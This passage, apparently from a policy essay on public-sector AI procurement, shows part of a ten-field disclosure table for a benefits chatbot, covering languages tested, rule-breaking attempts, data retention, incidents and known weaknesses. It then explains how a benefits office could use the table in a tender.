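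| 5. Languages tested | English, as above. Spanish: 100 questions, 9 wrong. Somali: not tested. | SB 53 report lists the model's supported languages, but not error rates |
| 6. Attempts to make it break its rules | 40 forbidden requests. 1 worked on the first try, 3 within ten tries. Filters on. | AIUC-1 tests; AILuminate for harmful content |
| 7. Residents' conversations | Vendor and cloud host keep them for 30 days. Developer keeps none. Nobody trains on them. | FactSheet; a SOC 2 report on how the vendor protects them |
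| 8. Who checked | Two caseworkers from another county marked fields 3 to 5. The vendor ran field 6 itself. | AIUC-1 audit; full SAFE AI card |
| 9. Changes and incidents | New model on 14 September; all tests repeated by 25 September. In August it quoted an old housing rule for six days. | SAFE AI card's version record |
| 10. Known weakness | Part-time earnings: 7 of 40 answers wrong | SAFE AI card |

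The benefits office could compare most of these entries with the requirements it has written. Two wrong refusals in 300 is within its limit of three, and 344 correct answers out of 400 is 86%, above its minimum of 80%. But given the interval in field 3, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be more than twice the 1% limit, so the office should run its own test before it signs.

The unflattering entries are the most useful because the office learns from them to send questions about part-time earnings to a caseworker and not to offer the chatbot in Somali. The form should therefore require vendors to write "not tested" wherever they haven't tested something, and the scoring panel should prefer that answer to a claim without a number. A food bank could use the same ten fields, with wrong addresses and opening hours in place of wrong refusals.

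Existing schemes could supply at least part of eight fields. They can't supply fields 3 and 4, which matter most to residents because those figures depend on local benefit rules. Counties that pooled their questions could submit them to NIST's evaluation programme, but the counties would still need to run those questions on the finished products.

Buyers could use such a page without any change in the law. The office could attach it to its tender, fill in the first column and ask every bidder to complete the second. The GovAI Coalition could have a wider effect by adding fields 3 to 6 to its FactSheet, since Kuehnert and colleagues report that more than 600 public bodies now belong to the coalition.
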